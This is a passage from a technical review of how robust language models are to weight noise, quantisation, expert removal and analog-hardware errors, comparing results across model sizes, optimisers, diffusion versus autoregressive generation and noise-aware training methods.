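Most noise results so far come from chat models with seven or eight billion weights that generate text one token at a time. How much damage a model can withstand varies widely across sizes and types, and among models of the same size that were trained differently.

### Bigger models

Chen and colleagues repeated their noise test on six Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and its scores declined smoothly. Larger models had clearer basins. The basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety.

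Width here means the standard deviation σ of the noise. The same σ moves a model with more weights farther from its starting point. If the edge of the basin is at σ = 0.003 for the 7-billion-weight model and σ = 0.006 for the 32-billion-weight model, noise at that edge moves the first model a distance of 251 and the second about 1,070.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have wider basins because they have more weights than they need. That may be right, but a small model gets fewer questions right, probably by smaller margins, so its answers would change sooner even if it had plenty of spare weights. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 also magnifies random variation in models with low scores. And tests on one family of models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other features of the family's training.

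Other experiments also suggest that larger models tolerate more damage. Removing about 30 per cent of the layers harmed the smallest OPT model far more than the two larger ones. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared much smaller models under noise proportional to each weight. For ordinary language models, the estimated noise level at which loss rises by 2 per cent was 0.19 at 45 million weights and 0.28 at 125 million.

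The limit reported for the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 is only 0.03, which seems to reverse the trend, but it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. It marks a 2 per cent fall in accuracy on written mathematics problems, where a single wrong token can spoil an answer. Nobody seems to have measured loss under the same relative noise across one model family ranging from millions to tens of billions of weights.

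### Longer training

Chen and colleagues also tracked the width of a basin during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. In their GPT-2-style model with 127 million weights, the basin widened steadily. They attribute this to the usual training methods, which tend to drift toward flat regions, and suggest that training past the point where loss stops improving might still make a model more robust.

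Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained small models from scratch on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, added the same amount of Gaussian noise to each, and measured how much perplexity rose on held-out web text. Perplexity rose more in models trained on more tokens. With strong noise, this sensitivity eventually outweighed the benefit of extra training, so heavily trained models did worse than moderately trained ones.

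The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Chen and colleagues | Springer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 127 million weights | 15 to 90 million weights, mainly 30 million |
| Training | Up to about 160 tokens per weight | About 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight at 30 million |
| What they compared | Stages of one training run | Separate runs, each trained to completion |
| Noise | Same σ for every weight | Fixed multiple of each matrix's spread before training |
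| Measure | Width of the basin | Rise in perplexity at a fixed noise strength |

The noise units don't explain the conflict, because both groups kept the noise fixed in absolute terms as training went on. If the weights grew during training, the noise became weaker relative to them, which would make later models look more robust. This could account for part of the widening that Chen and colleagues saw, but it makes Springer and colleagues' result more striking.

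The use of perplexity doesn't explain the greater damage to the better-trained model either. A rise of 0.1 in loss adds 4.2 to the perplexity of a model that starts at 40, but only 3.2 to that of a better-trained model that starts at 30. Perplexity therefore understates the extra damage to the better-trained model, and Springer and colleagues still found more damage in that model.

The amount of training does more to reconcile the two results. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. Chen and colleagues trained on up to eight times that amount, roughly where the experiments of Springer and colleagues begin. Robustness may grow early in training and shrink later, in which case both results would be correct.

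A model's basin can also widen even as each unit of noise raises its loss more. If the edge of the basin is the noise level at which loss passes some fixed value, a better model starts farther below that value, so its loss can rise more before it reaches the edge. Springer and colleagues saw something like this when the perplexity of their noisy models first fell with longer training and only later rose.

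Neither explanation is proven. Chen and colleagues show the widening in a plot for one model, whose stages differ in learning rate (the size of each training step) as well as in the amount of training. Springer and colleagues removed that difference by reducing the learning rate to zero in every run, so their comparison is cleaner. Measuring how much noise it takes to raise loss by a fixed amount, in models trained on 5 to 4,000 tokens per weight, would show whether robustness rises and then falls with more training.

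Large models may well be affected too. Springer and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The second scored about 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. They found no such drop in the 7-billion-weight OLMo pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

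### The choice of optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each matrix as a whole, with equal strength in every direction. Li and colleagues trained models of 30 to 600 million weights with both, and Muon reached a lower loss in every comparison.

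They then added noise to each matrix, with its relative strength set as a fraction of the matrix's own length. Models trained with AdamW tolerated more noise than those trained with Muon at every size and amount of training, and it typically took 1.4 times as much noise to raise their loss by a given amount. Muon's disadvantage grew with more training text. At a relative strength of 0.2, the noisy AdamW models had lower loss than the noisy Muon models from 20 tokens per weight onward at 30 million weights, and already at 5 tokens per weight at 600 million.

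Li and colleagues use the margin-to-spread ratio to explain such differences. This ratio is the gap between the correct token's logit and the mean of the wrong logits, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong logits. For a whole model, they take the median ratio over the positions in held-out text where the undamaged model's top token is correct.

If the right token's logit is 14 and the wrong logits average −1 with a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is 15/3 = 5. With a standard deviation of 5, the ratio would be 3, and some wrong logits would be much closer to the right one. Multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change the ratio, so the ratio doesn't reflect how shrinking the last matrix flattens the output probabilities.

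Li and colleagues ranked 72 trained models by this ratio and by how much noise it took to raise their loss by 0.05 or 0.1. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83, so the ratio, which is calculated on the intact model, predicts fairly well which models will withstand noise. The models also differ in size and amount of training, and either could affect both the ratio and the noise tolerance, so the correlation doesn't show that a large ratio causes robustness.

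The ratio also doesn't explain the difference between the two optimisers when there is little training text, because Muon's models have the larger ratio but AdamW's models still tolerate more noise. This is probably why the correlation is higher within each optimiser (0.87 to 0.89 for AdamW and 0.92 to 0.93 for Muon) than across all the models together.

Li and colleagues studied the ratio mathematically in a very simple memory, a single matrix that links N pairs of random vectors of length d. They call N/d the data budget and use it to represent the number of training tokens per weight. They proved that, for both the Muon optimiser and plain gradient descent, the ratio after one training step falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(N/d) when the budget is large, so storing four times as many pairs in the same matrix roughly halves it.

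This suggests why longer training could make a model more fragile. If later training stores more facts in the same weights, each correct answer outscores the alternatives by a smaller margin. The theorem covers only one step in one matrix, so applying it to language models is a guess.

The theorem also predicts that, as the memory fills, plain gradient descent's ratio will be up to 3π/8 (about 1.18) times Muon's. It doesn't cover AdamW. When Li and colleagues tried a simplified AdamW step in the same memory, its ratio stayed below Muon's at every budget they tested, so the theory explains only part of what they found in language models.

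### Training with noise in the weights

Instead of hoping that training produces a robust model, researchers can train for robustness directly. Chen and colleagues call their method the Gaussian-augmented optimizer, or GO. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of text and draw Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 for every weight.
2. Run the model with the noisy weights and measure its loss.
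3. Calculate how the weights should change to reduce that loss.
4. Apply the change to the clean weights and throw the noise away.

The noise is never the same twice, so the model can't learn to cancel any particular pattern and can only move to weights where most noise does little harm. Small noise adds ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures to the loss, so GO accepts a slightly higher clean loss to reduce curvature. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 3.00 and a curvature sum of 4,000, and another has a loss of 3.05 and a curvature sum of 1,000. At σ = 0.01 their noisy losses are 3.20 and 3.10, so GO favors the second setting, even though ordinary training would favor the first for its lower clean loss.

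Chen and colleagues tested GO on their 127-million-weight model against AdamW and two other methods meant to find flat regions. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, trains against a harmful change to the weights instead of a random one. Continuous dropout adds noise to the activations. The table gives the loss for the strongest setting of each that they tried:

| Training method | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.035 |
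|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
| SAM | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 5.01 |
| Continuous dropout | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.72 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

At the strongest noise, the AdamW model's perplexity is about 1,650 and the GO model's is about 34. GO protects against noise well beyond the level used in its training. Continuous dropout comes close to GO at σ = 0.035, but its loss without damage is much worse.

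Without noise, a model trained with GO performs slightly worse than one trained with AdamW. Its loss is 0.06 higher, which raises perplexity from about 21 to 22. The gap narrowed to 0.03 when training ran for 300,000 steps instead of 40,000. GO needs no more passes through the model than AdamW, whereas SAM needs twice as many. However, the algorithm as written gives every example in a batch its own noisy copy of the weights. Computers normally save time by applying one set of weights to the whole batch, so in practice a group of examples would have to share the same noise.

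Results on other tests were mixed. Chen and colleagues point to small gains for GO's model, such as 32.9 per cent against 32.4 for AdamW's on predicting the last word of a passage. But GO's model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings (38.0 against 40.2), and on easy science questions (41.2 against 44.1).

GO also helped preserve what the model had learned during later training. After both models were trained on a set of instructions, loss on web text had risen by 0.55 for the AdamW model and by 0.40 for the GO model.

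GO may have worked partly by making the weights larger. Noise with a fixed σ does less harm to larger weights, and normalisation layers let many of a transformer's matrices grow without changing its output much. A model could then withstand more noise without storing information more redundantly. Testing both models with noise of the same strength relative to their weights would separate the effect of larger weights from that of more redundant storage. The experiment also used a very small model, so it doesn't show what drawbacks GO would have for a model with billions of weights.

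### Language models that can postpone a decision

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes from left to right and can't change a token after writing it. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds. It usually starts with its highest-confidence predictions, so it can leave uncertain words until more of the surrounding text is in place.

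Feng and colleagues compared autoregressive and diffusion language models by adding noise proportional to each weight. They used the same noise throughout each answer, to match the effect of a faulty chip, and left the embedding table and the final matrix intact. They trained matched pairs of models with 45 million and 125 million weights. At 8 billion weights, they compared two public models, the autoregressive Llama-3-8B and the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, which have the same number of layers and the same width.

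| Size | Measure | Autoregressive, at noise 0.15 | Diffusion, at noise 0.15 | Noise tolerated (autoregressive, diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Loss | +1.14% | +0.84% | 0.19, 0.27 |
| 125 million | Loss | +0.75% | +0.19% | 0.28, 0.58 |
| 8 billion | Accuracy in school mathematics | 74.8% → 51.2% | 70.2% → 62.8% | 0.03, 0.09 |

The diffusion models withstood 1.4, 2.1 and 3 times as much noise. The limits in the last column are provisional, and each is the point at which the measure in that row worsens by 2 per cent.

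Feng and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that the many rounds average out the errors. Drawing new noise in every round should then help, because independent errors cancel better than repeated ones, but it gave no consistent advantage. The other is that waiting to fix a token prevents mistakes. To test this, they forced the model to fix a token early or late, keeping the prompt, the noise and the number of rounds the same. In the 45-million-weight model, 84 per cent of what followed failed to match the reference when the model had to fix the token in the first round, compared with 27 per cent when it could wait until round 8. The result for the 125-million-weight model was nearly the same.

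In the same study, the correct token's margin grew steadily as more of the surrounding text was filled in. Noise lowered it by at most 0.54, which was less than the context added. Random surrounding text nearly eliminated the margin, so the quality of the context matters as well as the amount.

LLaDA-8B withstood noise better when it used more rounds per answer. With 64 rounds, noise cut its mathematics score by 40 per cent (from 38.1 to 22.7), compared with 32 per cent for Llama-3-8B. With 512 rounds, LLaDA-8B lost 4 per cent (from 74.1 to 71.2), but each answer took nearly eight times as long.

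Waiting can't explain everything in the table, because loss is measured on predictions made from correct text, so neither kind of model is given its own mistakes as input. The advantage in the matched pairs must have another source. Perhaps a diffusion model predicts a blank with a larger margin because it sees the words on both sides. The two kinds of model also define loss differently, so even percentage changes are hard to compare.

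The 8-billion-weight models are hard to compare for a different reason. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 6.5 times as many as LLaDA-8B, which works out to about 1,900 tokens per weight for Llama and 290 for LLaDA. Feng and colleagues treat this as a handicap for LLaDA and conclude that its robustness comes from the way it generates text. But if Springer and colleagues are right, the extra training could have made Llama-3-8B more fragile. A fair test needs large models of both kinds trained on the same text, and Feng and colleagues matched the training text only for their small models.

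A broader simulation, which tested two diffusion models and two autoregressive models on eight benchmarks, found the same pattern and has the same weakness. The autoregressive models led without noise, had lost their lead at a noise strength of 0.1, and were behind by 20 to 45 percentage points at 0.3. The gap was largest in written mathematics, where an early mistake can ruin a long answer, and smallest on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Postponing decisions would produce this pattern, although 20 points is a large gap for questions with such short answers.

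### Models that read or draw pictures

Chen and colleagues found basins in three chat models that accept images and have 7 to 11 billion weights. In all three, reading text in a picture survived the most noise. Answering questions about charts, reasoning about specialist images and refusing hateful requests failed earlier. The researchers suggest that pre-training establishes basic perception firmly, while later training adds the other skills in a more fragile form. Reading text is also an easier task with a shorter answer, which would help it survive more noise.

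Diffusion image generators don't choose tokens, so they have no equivalent of the top token flipping. Damage slightly changes the correction they make to the picture at each step, so the picture should change gradually at first, even if a viewer would answer yes or no when asked whether it still shows a dog.

Suppose a generator turns static into a picture in n steps, each covering 1/n of the way. If damage adds an error of length e to every prediction, each step contributes e/n to the total error. When the errors all point the same way, they add up to e, however many steps there are. When they are independent, they add up to only about e/√n, which for 50 steps is about a seventh of e.

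The first case is probably closer to the truth. The generator uses the same damaged weights at every step, and successive steps receive similar pictures, so they should make similar errors, which extra steps would do little to average out. Extra steps helped LLaDA because it could leave a doubtful word blank, but an image generator revises the whole picture at every step and has no obvious way to do the same.

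Each error also changes the input to the next step. The generator learned to turn disturbed pictures into plausible ones, so it may recover from a small error and finish with a clean picture that differs from the one the undamaged model would have made. Early steps mostly settle the layout and later ones the detail, so early errors would tend to change what the picture shows, while late ones would leave grain or blotches that no later step can remove. These are inferences from how the method works, and they could fail under stronger damage if the generator treats its own errors as part of the picture.

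A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes a picture from a list of random numbers in a single pass, so errors can't accumulate over repeated steps. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched off selected units in trained GANs, which has the same effect as setting every weight that reads from those units to zero. In a GAN that drew churches, switching off a small group of units removed trees from the scenes. Switching off units that produced visual flaws improved the pictures.

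The artist Mario Klingemann used cruder damage in *Neural Glitch*, a series he began in 2018. He randomly altered, deleted or swapped the weights of trained GANs. He selected the resulting distorted pictures for their interest, so they can't show how quickly pictures deteriorate as damage grows. The work on churches is better evidence about how GANs store objects. It suggests that a GAN can store some kinds of object in a few units, and that targeted damage to those units can remove the objects cleanly.

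### Switching off experts

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, switched off the half of the experts with the lowest activation in every layer of five mixture-of-experts models. They found that the damage depended greatly on how the model used the remaining experts.

The router picks the experts to which it gives the highest probabilities, and these probabilities also set how strongly each chosen expert contributes. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the contributions use the probabilities as they are, so they add up to less than 1. In IBM's Granite models and Qwen3, the model rescales them to add up to 1. After switching off an expert, one can leave its place empty or give it to the next most probable expert, and in each case one can rescale the contributions or not. Cheng and colleagues tried four combinations on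 exactly the same set of missing experts and measured perplexity:

| Model | All experts | Place empty | Place empty, survivors rescaled to 1 | Place filled, usual rule | Place filled, never rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite 3B | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
| Granite 1B | 9.2 | 256 | 187 | 73.3 | 4,096 |
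| Qwen3-30B | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

Each model did worst when its experts' contributions were scaled by a different rule from the one used in training. Suppose the chosen experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite have contributions that add up to 0.3, and the ones still working account for 0.2. Rescaling the survivors to add up to 1 makes each of them five times as strong as in training, so their output overwhelms the running vector. Enlarging a single matrix in Llama 3.1-8B had the same effect. In Granite and Qwen3, the opposite mistake makes the experts' output too weak.

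When some experts were removed and the remaining ones were rescaled, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's perplexity rose to 258,622. Removing the same experts without rescaling raised it only to 17.2, less than twice its normal value. The higher figure is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the missing experts held, and an experimenter who rescaled would have wrongly concluded that the model has no redundancy.

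Even with the best treatment, perplexity rose by about a third in Qwen3-30B but to 21 times its normal value in OLMoE. The two least damaged models are also the two largest, which fits the other evidence on size, although OLMoE did worse than the much smaller Granite models. It also matters which experts are removed. Qwen3-30B still worked without half of its experts, although it fails without the three that Su and colleagues identified. Cheng and colleagues removed the least active experts, so they almost certainly left those three in place.

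Low perplexity alone is also not enough. With half its experts missing, OLMoE solved none of the school mathematics problems under strict marking, however the researchers treated the remaining experts. When they left the missing experts' places empty, the model scored 24 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing, but 58 per cent on a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would score 50.

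## How much weight error do models meet in use?

People who run language models often accept errors in the weights to save memory. A model with seven billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantisation, changes nearly every weight a little. Engineers are also developing chips that store each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, which is never set exactly and drifts over time. We can calculate the relative noise strength of both kinds of error and compare it with the levels that break models.

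### Rounding as noise

A quantised weight can take only a few evenly spaced values, or levels. If the step Δ between levels is small compared with the spread of the weights, a weight is about equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbouring levels. Rounding it to the nearer level then gives an error that is close to uniform on [−Δ/2, Δ/2], with a standard deviation of Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ.

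Take a matrix whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation r, and clip any weight beyond 4r to that limit, which affects about one in 16,000. With b bits and levels arranged symmetrically around zero, there are 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 levels on each side, so

Δ = 4r / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

| Bits | Levels on each side of zero | Step | Relative noise strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 0.03r | 0.009 |
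| 4 | 7 | 0.57r | 0.165 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33r | 0.385 |
| 2 | 1 | 4r | 0.93 |

The formula fails at 2 bits, where it would give 1.15, because the only levels left are −4r, 0 and 4r, and 95 per cent of the weights become zero. The 2-bit figure of 0.93 instead comes from averaging the squared error directly over the Gaussian distribution.

By the earlier estimates of r, random noise starts to lower Qwen2.5-7B's coding score at a relative strength somewhere between 0.13 and 0.36, and removes it between 0.30 and 0.55. LLaMA2 stops writing fluently beyond 0.4. The error from rounding to 8 bits is less than a tenth of any of these levels. The error from rounding to 4 bits is in the range where coding may begin to suffer, and the error from 3 bits is in the range where it may disappear.

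Practical 4-bit formats have less error than the example because they give each small block of weights its own step. The largest of 64 Gaussian weights is typically about 2.6r from zero, so a step just large enough to cover the block gives an error of 0.11 at 4 bits and 0.25 at 3 bits.

### What happens as the bits run out

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, rounded the weights of ten models and scored them on 11 tests. They report retention, the share of a model's above-chance score that remains after rounding. For example, a model that falls from 80 to 60 per cent on a four-option test, where guessing yields 25 per cent, keeps 35 of its 55 points above chance, or 64 per cent. For the Qwen3 models they used GPTQ, which compensates for rounding errors by adjusting the weights it hasn't yet rounded.

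| Qwen3 model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 100.7% | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 100.8% | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 billion | 100.1% | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 100.2% | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 100.1% | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

The smallest model loses a large part of its ability with each step below 8 bits. The largest keeps most of its ability down to 3 bits and then loses nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues saw the same contrast between small and large models with random noise.

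Bit widths are too coarse to show how sharply the score drops. Going from 8 to 4 bits multiplies the rounding error by 18, and removing each further bit more than doubles it. If the 14-billion-weight model's errors were like those in the worked example, the noise that removes 90 per cent of its score would be at most about 2.5 times the noise that removes 10 per cent. That range is narrow enough to count as a collapse, but whole-number bit widths can't show it in more detail because there are none between 3 and 2.

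The rounding method matters as much as the number of bits. When Zhou and colleagues simply rounded each weight of Qwen2.5-7B, the model kept 94 per cent of its ability at 4 bits and 40 per cent at 3 bits, roughly as expected from the random-noise results. With SPQR, which uses higher precision for the weights whose rounding does the most harm, it kept 92 per cent at 3 bits.

Other recent measurements also show that quantizing to 8 or 4 bits usually reduces performance only slightly. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found several 8-bit methods within 2.5 per cent of full precision in most cases, and more variable results at 4 bits. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), the largest loss across five models was 3.1 percentage points, although the kinds of mistake changed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports typical losses of 1 to 4 per cent, but Llama-2-7B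 lost 14 per cent on a toxicity test at 4 bits.

Rounding weights to fewer bits can do less harm. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 95.3 per cent at 16 bits, 92.1 at 4 bits and 65.1 at 8 bits. Weight errors are much smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so their size can't explain this. One possible cause is that some 8-bit schemes also round the activations.

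In the same amount of memory, a 4-bit model can have twice as many weights as an 8-bit one. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that using more weights at lower precision improved accuracy and perplexity down to 4 bits. Below that, the extra weights no longer made up for the rounding error.

### How rounding error differs from random noise

Rounding error is at most Δ/2 in size, unless the weight lies beyond the clipping limit. The error also depends on the weight. At 3 bits in the worked example, rounding sets the half of the weights with magnitude below 0.67r to zero, so it partly resembles deleting the smallest weights. The same weights always round the same way, so the error can't be averaged over repeated random draws.

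The direction of the error matters too. Zhou and colleagues compare the output of a weight matrix with the error that rounding adds to it, in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M compares the length of the weights with the length of their errors. S measures how strongly the model's actual inputs act on the weights, and N measures how strongly those inputs act on the errors. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its N is an average. Rounding errors can have an N above or below that average. At 3 bits, plain rounding had large errors and a high N, while SPQR had smaller errors and a lower N.

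N also depends on the task. With the same rounded weights, it was higher for school mathematics than for ordinary text or commonsense questions. Models may therefore fail early at mathematics partly because its inputs increase the effect of the rounding errors, not only because its answers are long.

Errors also change as they pass through the layers. Zhou and colleagues describe this with a recurrence:

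Rₗ₊₁ ≈ GₗRₗ + Qₗ

Here Rₗ is the accumulated error energy relative to the signal, Qₗ is the new error from layer l, and Gₗ is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks the old error. Suppose Q is 0.01 in each of 30 layers. If G is 1.1, the final R is 1.6, so the error has more energy than the signal. If G is 0.95, the final R is 0.16. In the Qwen3 models at 3 bits, the middle layers of the smaller models kept enlarging errors, while those of the larger models mostly preserved or slightly shrank them. This is direct evidence for one reason larger models tolerate more damage.

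Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, argue that rounding weights to 2 bits causes a different kind of failure from rounding them to 4 bits. When Llama-3.1-8B no longer ranked the right answer to a factual question first, that answer usually stayed among the top five tokens at 4 bits but fell thousands of places at 2 bits, where the model produced common words such as "the". Copying an internal vector from the intact model into the damaged one often restored the answer at 4 bits but not at 2.

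They also found that the 4-bit error resembled random noise, while the 2-bit error lay mostly along the directions the model uses for its signal. This is expected when most weights round to zero, because the error in each of those weights is the weight with its sign reversed. The two failures look different, but the 2-bit error in the worked example is more than five times as large as the 4-bit error, so damage could increase steadily from one to the other without a threshold.

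### Why a few outliers spoil the rest

Suppose a matrix has r = 0.01 and one weight of 0.3. Covering that weight with 4 bits requires a step of 0.043, which rounds 97 per cent of the other weights to zero. Clipping at 0.04 keeps the step small but cuts the outlier to 13 per cent of its size, which could be disastrous if it is a super weight. Storing the outlier separately avoids both problems. If one weight in 10,000 needed this, a seven-billion-weight model would use about 4 megabytes for the outliers and their positions, compared with 3.5 gigabytes for the other weights.

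Giving each block its own step also limits the damage, because an outlier increases the rounding error only in its own block. When *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) used a single step for each whole matrix, plain rounding collapsed at 5 bits, and every method it tested failed badly at 4.

Outliers in the activations cause similar trouble when a scheme rounds activations as well as weights. Some older models with more than six billion weights got much worse at 8 bits for this reason, and researchers suspected that size was the cause. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found that training settings mattered more than size. When training pushed weights more strongly toward zero, rounding reduced a six-billion-weight model's performance by 0.09 per cent instead of 1.36 per cent.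 Their 52-billion-weight model's performance fell by only 0.26 per cent.

### Weights stored as conductances

An ordinary processor fetches weights from memory before multiplying them, and the fetching can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. An analog in-memory chip does the multiplication inside the memory. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance g, which measures how easily current flows through it. A voltage x across the cell produces a current gx, and the currents from many cells add up to the weighted sum on a shared wire.

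Two types of cell are common. Phase-change memory stores a value in a material that is partly crystalline and partly amorphous. After programming, the amorphous part slowly relaxes and its conductance falls, as *Over-the-Air Multi-Sensor Inference with Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Resistive memory grows a thin conductive filament between two electrodes. The filament forms a little differently each time, so each write slightly misses its target. Charges trapped near the filament also change its conductance from one reading to the next.

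The errors are large compared with those from digital rounding. According to *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026), leading systems typically compute with 3 to 4 effective bits. If these effective bits are comparable with those in the worked example, the relative noise strength is between about 0.17 and 0.38, the range in which Qwen2.5-7B's coding ability declines or disappears.

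Device measurements lead to a similar figure. In *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025), the cells have conductances from 9 to 89 microsiemens, so if a matrix is clipped at 4r, r corresponds to about 10 microsiemens. *VeRA+* (2026) models resistive memory with a 5 per cent variation between devices and a random drift that reaches about 0.9 microsiemens after a day, assuming its logarithms are natural. For a weight near zero, at 49 microsiemens, these combine to give an error of about 0.26r. The conversion is rough because the two papers may describe different devices.

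Phase-change drift also shrinks all the weights together, as in the scaling experiments. If conductance is proportional to time to the power −0.05, after a day it is 57 per cent of its value at one second. A single multiplier can correct the shared part of the loss, but the differences between cells remain as noise.

Outliers do the same harm here as in rounding, because the largest weight has to fit within the conductance range. If each cell has an error of 2 per cent of that range, the error is 0.16r when the range is ±4r, and 0.8r when one outlier stretches it to ±20r. *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors* (2026) confirms that the largest weight influences the overall noise most, and that training which shrinks the weight range reduces the accuracy loss.

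### What analog errors do to language models

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated models of up to 14 billion weights on both types of memory. On resistive memory, one day after programming, the average score of Microsoft's Phi-4 on four multiple-choice tests fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent, close to guessing. Weight errors caused only part of this drop, since the simulation also read each wire with a 6-bit converter, which rounds and clips the sums.

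Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the lost score without training. Before storing each matrix, they multiplied it by matrices whose entries all have the same magnitude, which spreads every large weight over many cells. In a block of 64, an outlier of 30r becomes 64 contributions of 3.75r. The chip then reverses the mixing digitally, so only the errors change the result. Together with a correction for the average input, this raised Phi-4's score to 72.2 per cent. A model's tolerance of weight noise therefore depends on both what it has learned and how the chip represents its weights.

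The gain was smaller for small models. Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B came within 4 points of their normal scores with 6-bit and 8-bit converters, while models with one or two billion weights remained further below theirs.

Feng and colleagues fitted their noise model to errors measured on flash-memory chips. The best fit combined a constant amount of noise with noise that grows with the size of the weight. At a strength of 0.15, close to that of 4-bit rounding in the worked example, Llama-3-8B lost nearly a third of its mathematics score, which is more than models usually lose from 4-bit rounding. This may be partly because the noise disturbs the largest weights most, whereas rounding changes them very little relative to their size.

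*Attention Under Attack* (2026) found that a transformer's query, key and value matrices are the most sensitive to analog noise, while its feed-forward layers are comparatively robust. Engineers could keep the sensitive matrices on digital hardware, but they would lose some of the energy savings of analog hardware.

### Flipped bits

Resistive memory can also store bits, with a filament for 1 and none for 0. Write errors then matter only if they are large enough to flip a bit. Random faults in conventional memory also flip bits.

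A bit flip can change a weight negligibly or enormously, depending on which bit flips. In a 16-bit floating-point number, flipping the last bit of 0.01 changes it by less than 0.1 per cent. Flipping the top bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, turns 0.01 into 655. If one bit in 100 million flipped, a seven-billion-weight model in this format would have about 1,120 flipped bits, around 70 of them top exponent bits. A 4-bit integer has no exponent, so in the worked example a flip could change a weight by at most 4.6r.

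*Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks* (Emonds, Xi and Fröning, 2024) reports tests of image classifiers with flipped bits in their activations. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing between flip probabilities of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. When bits could flip only in the mantissa, the digits after the leading one, accuracy held until the flip probability reached about 10⁻¹.

A colleague of theirs applied the same simulated noise to Gemma-7b-it, a chat model from Google, and described the results in Heidelberg University's *How much “Brain Damage” can an LLM Tolerate?* (2024). The prompt asked for an explanation of quantum gravity:

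| Flip probability | Reply |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Coherent, with a few stray tokens |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Many nonsense tokens, but still on topic |
| 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ | Switches to Spanish, with a short but coherent explanation |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Drifts off topic and repeats words, including "nebst" nine times in a row |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Incoherent after the first paragraph |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Incoherent almost at once |

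The whole decline took place over a tenfold increase in noise. The output became repetitive before it became complete gibberish, which gives some support to the sequence suggested by the LLaMA 2 samples. But the test used only one prompt and added noise to the activations, not the weights. The code also added noise to the output of every module, including nested ones, so some values received noise more than once and the true flip rates were higher than stated.

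### Training models to expect the errors

Fine-tuning can make the most sensitive weights less sensitive before rounding. One method first identifies the outlier weights whose rounding would raise the loss most. At each training step, it adds random noise to only those weights and adjusts a small set of added weights to keep the loss low. Like the Gaussian-augmented optimizer, this reduces the curvature, but only for the outliers. After this fine-tuning, plain 4-bit rounding of LLaMA2-7B performed about as well as GPTQ, without storing any outliers separately. OPT models improved too.

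Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, trained models to tolerate a range of analog errors. In a reproduction of their hardware settings, Karfakis and Gupta compared the published scores with their own method, which needs no training:

| Model | Untreated | Trained for analog errors | Large weights spread out, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
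| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

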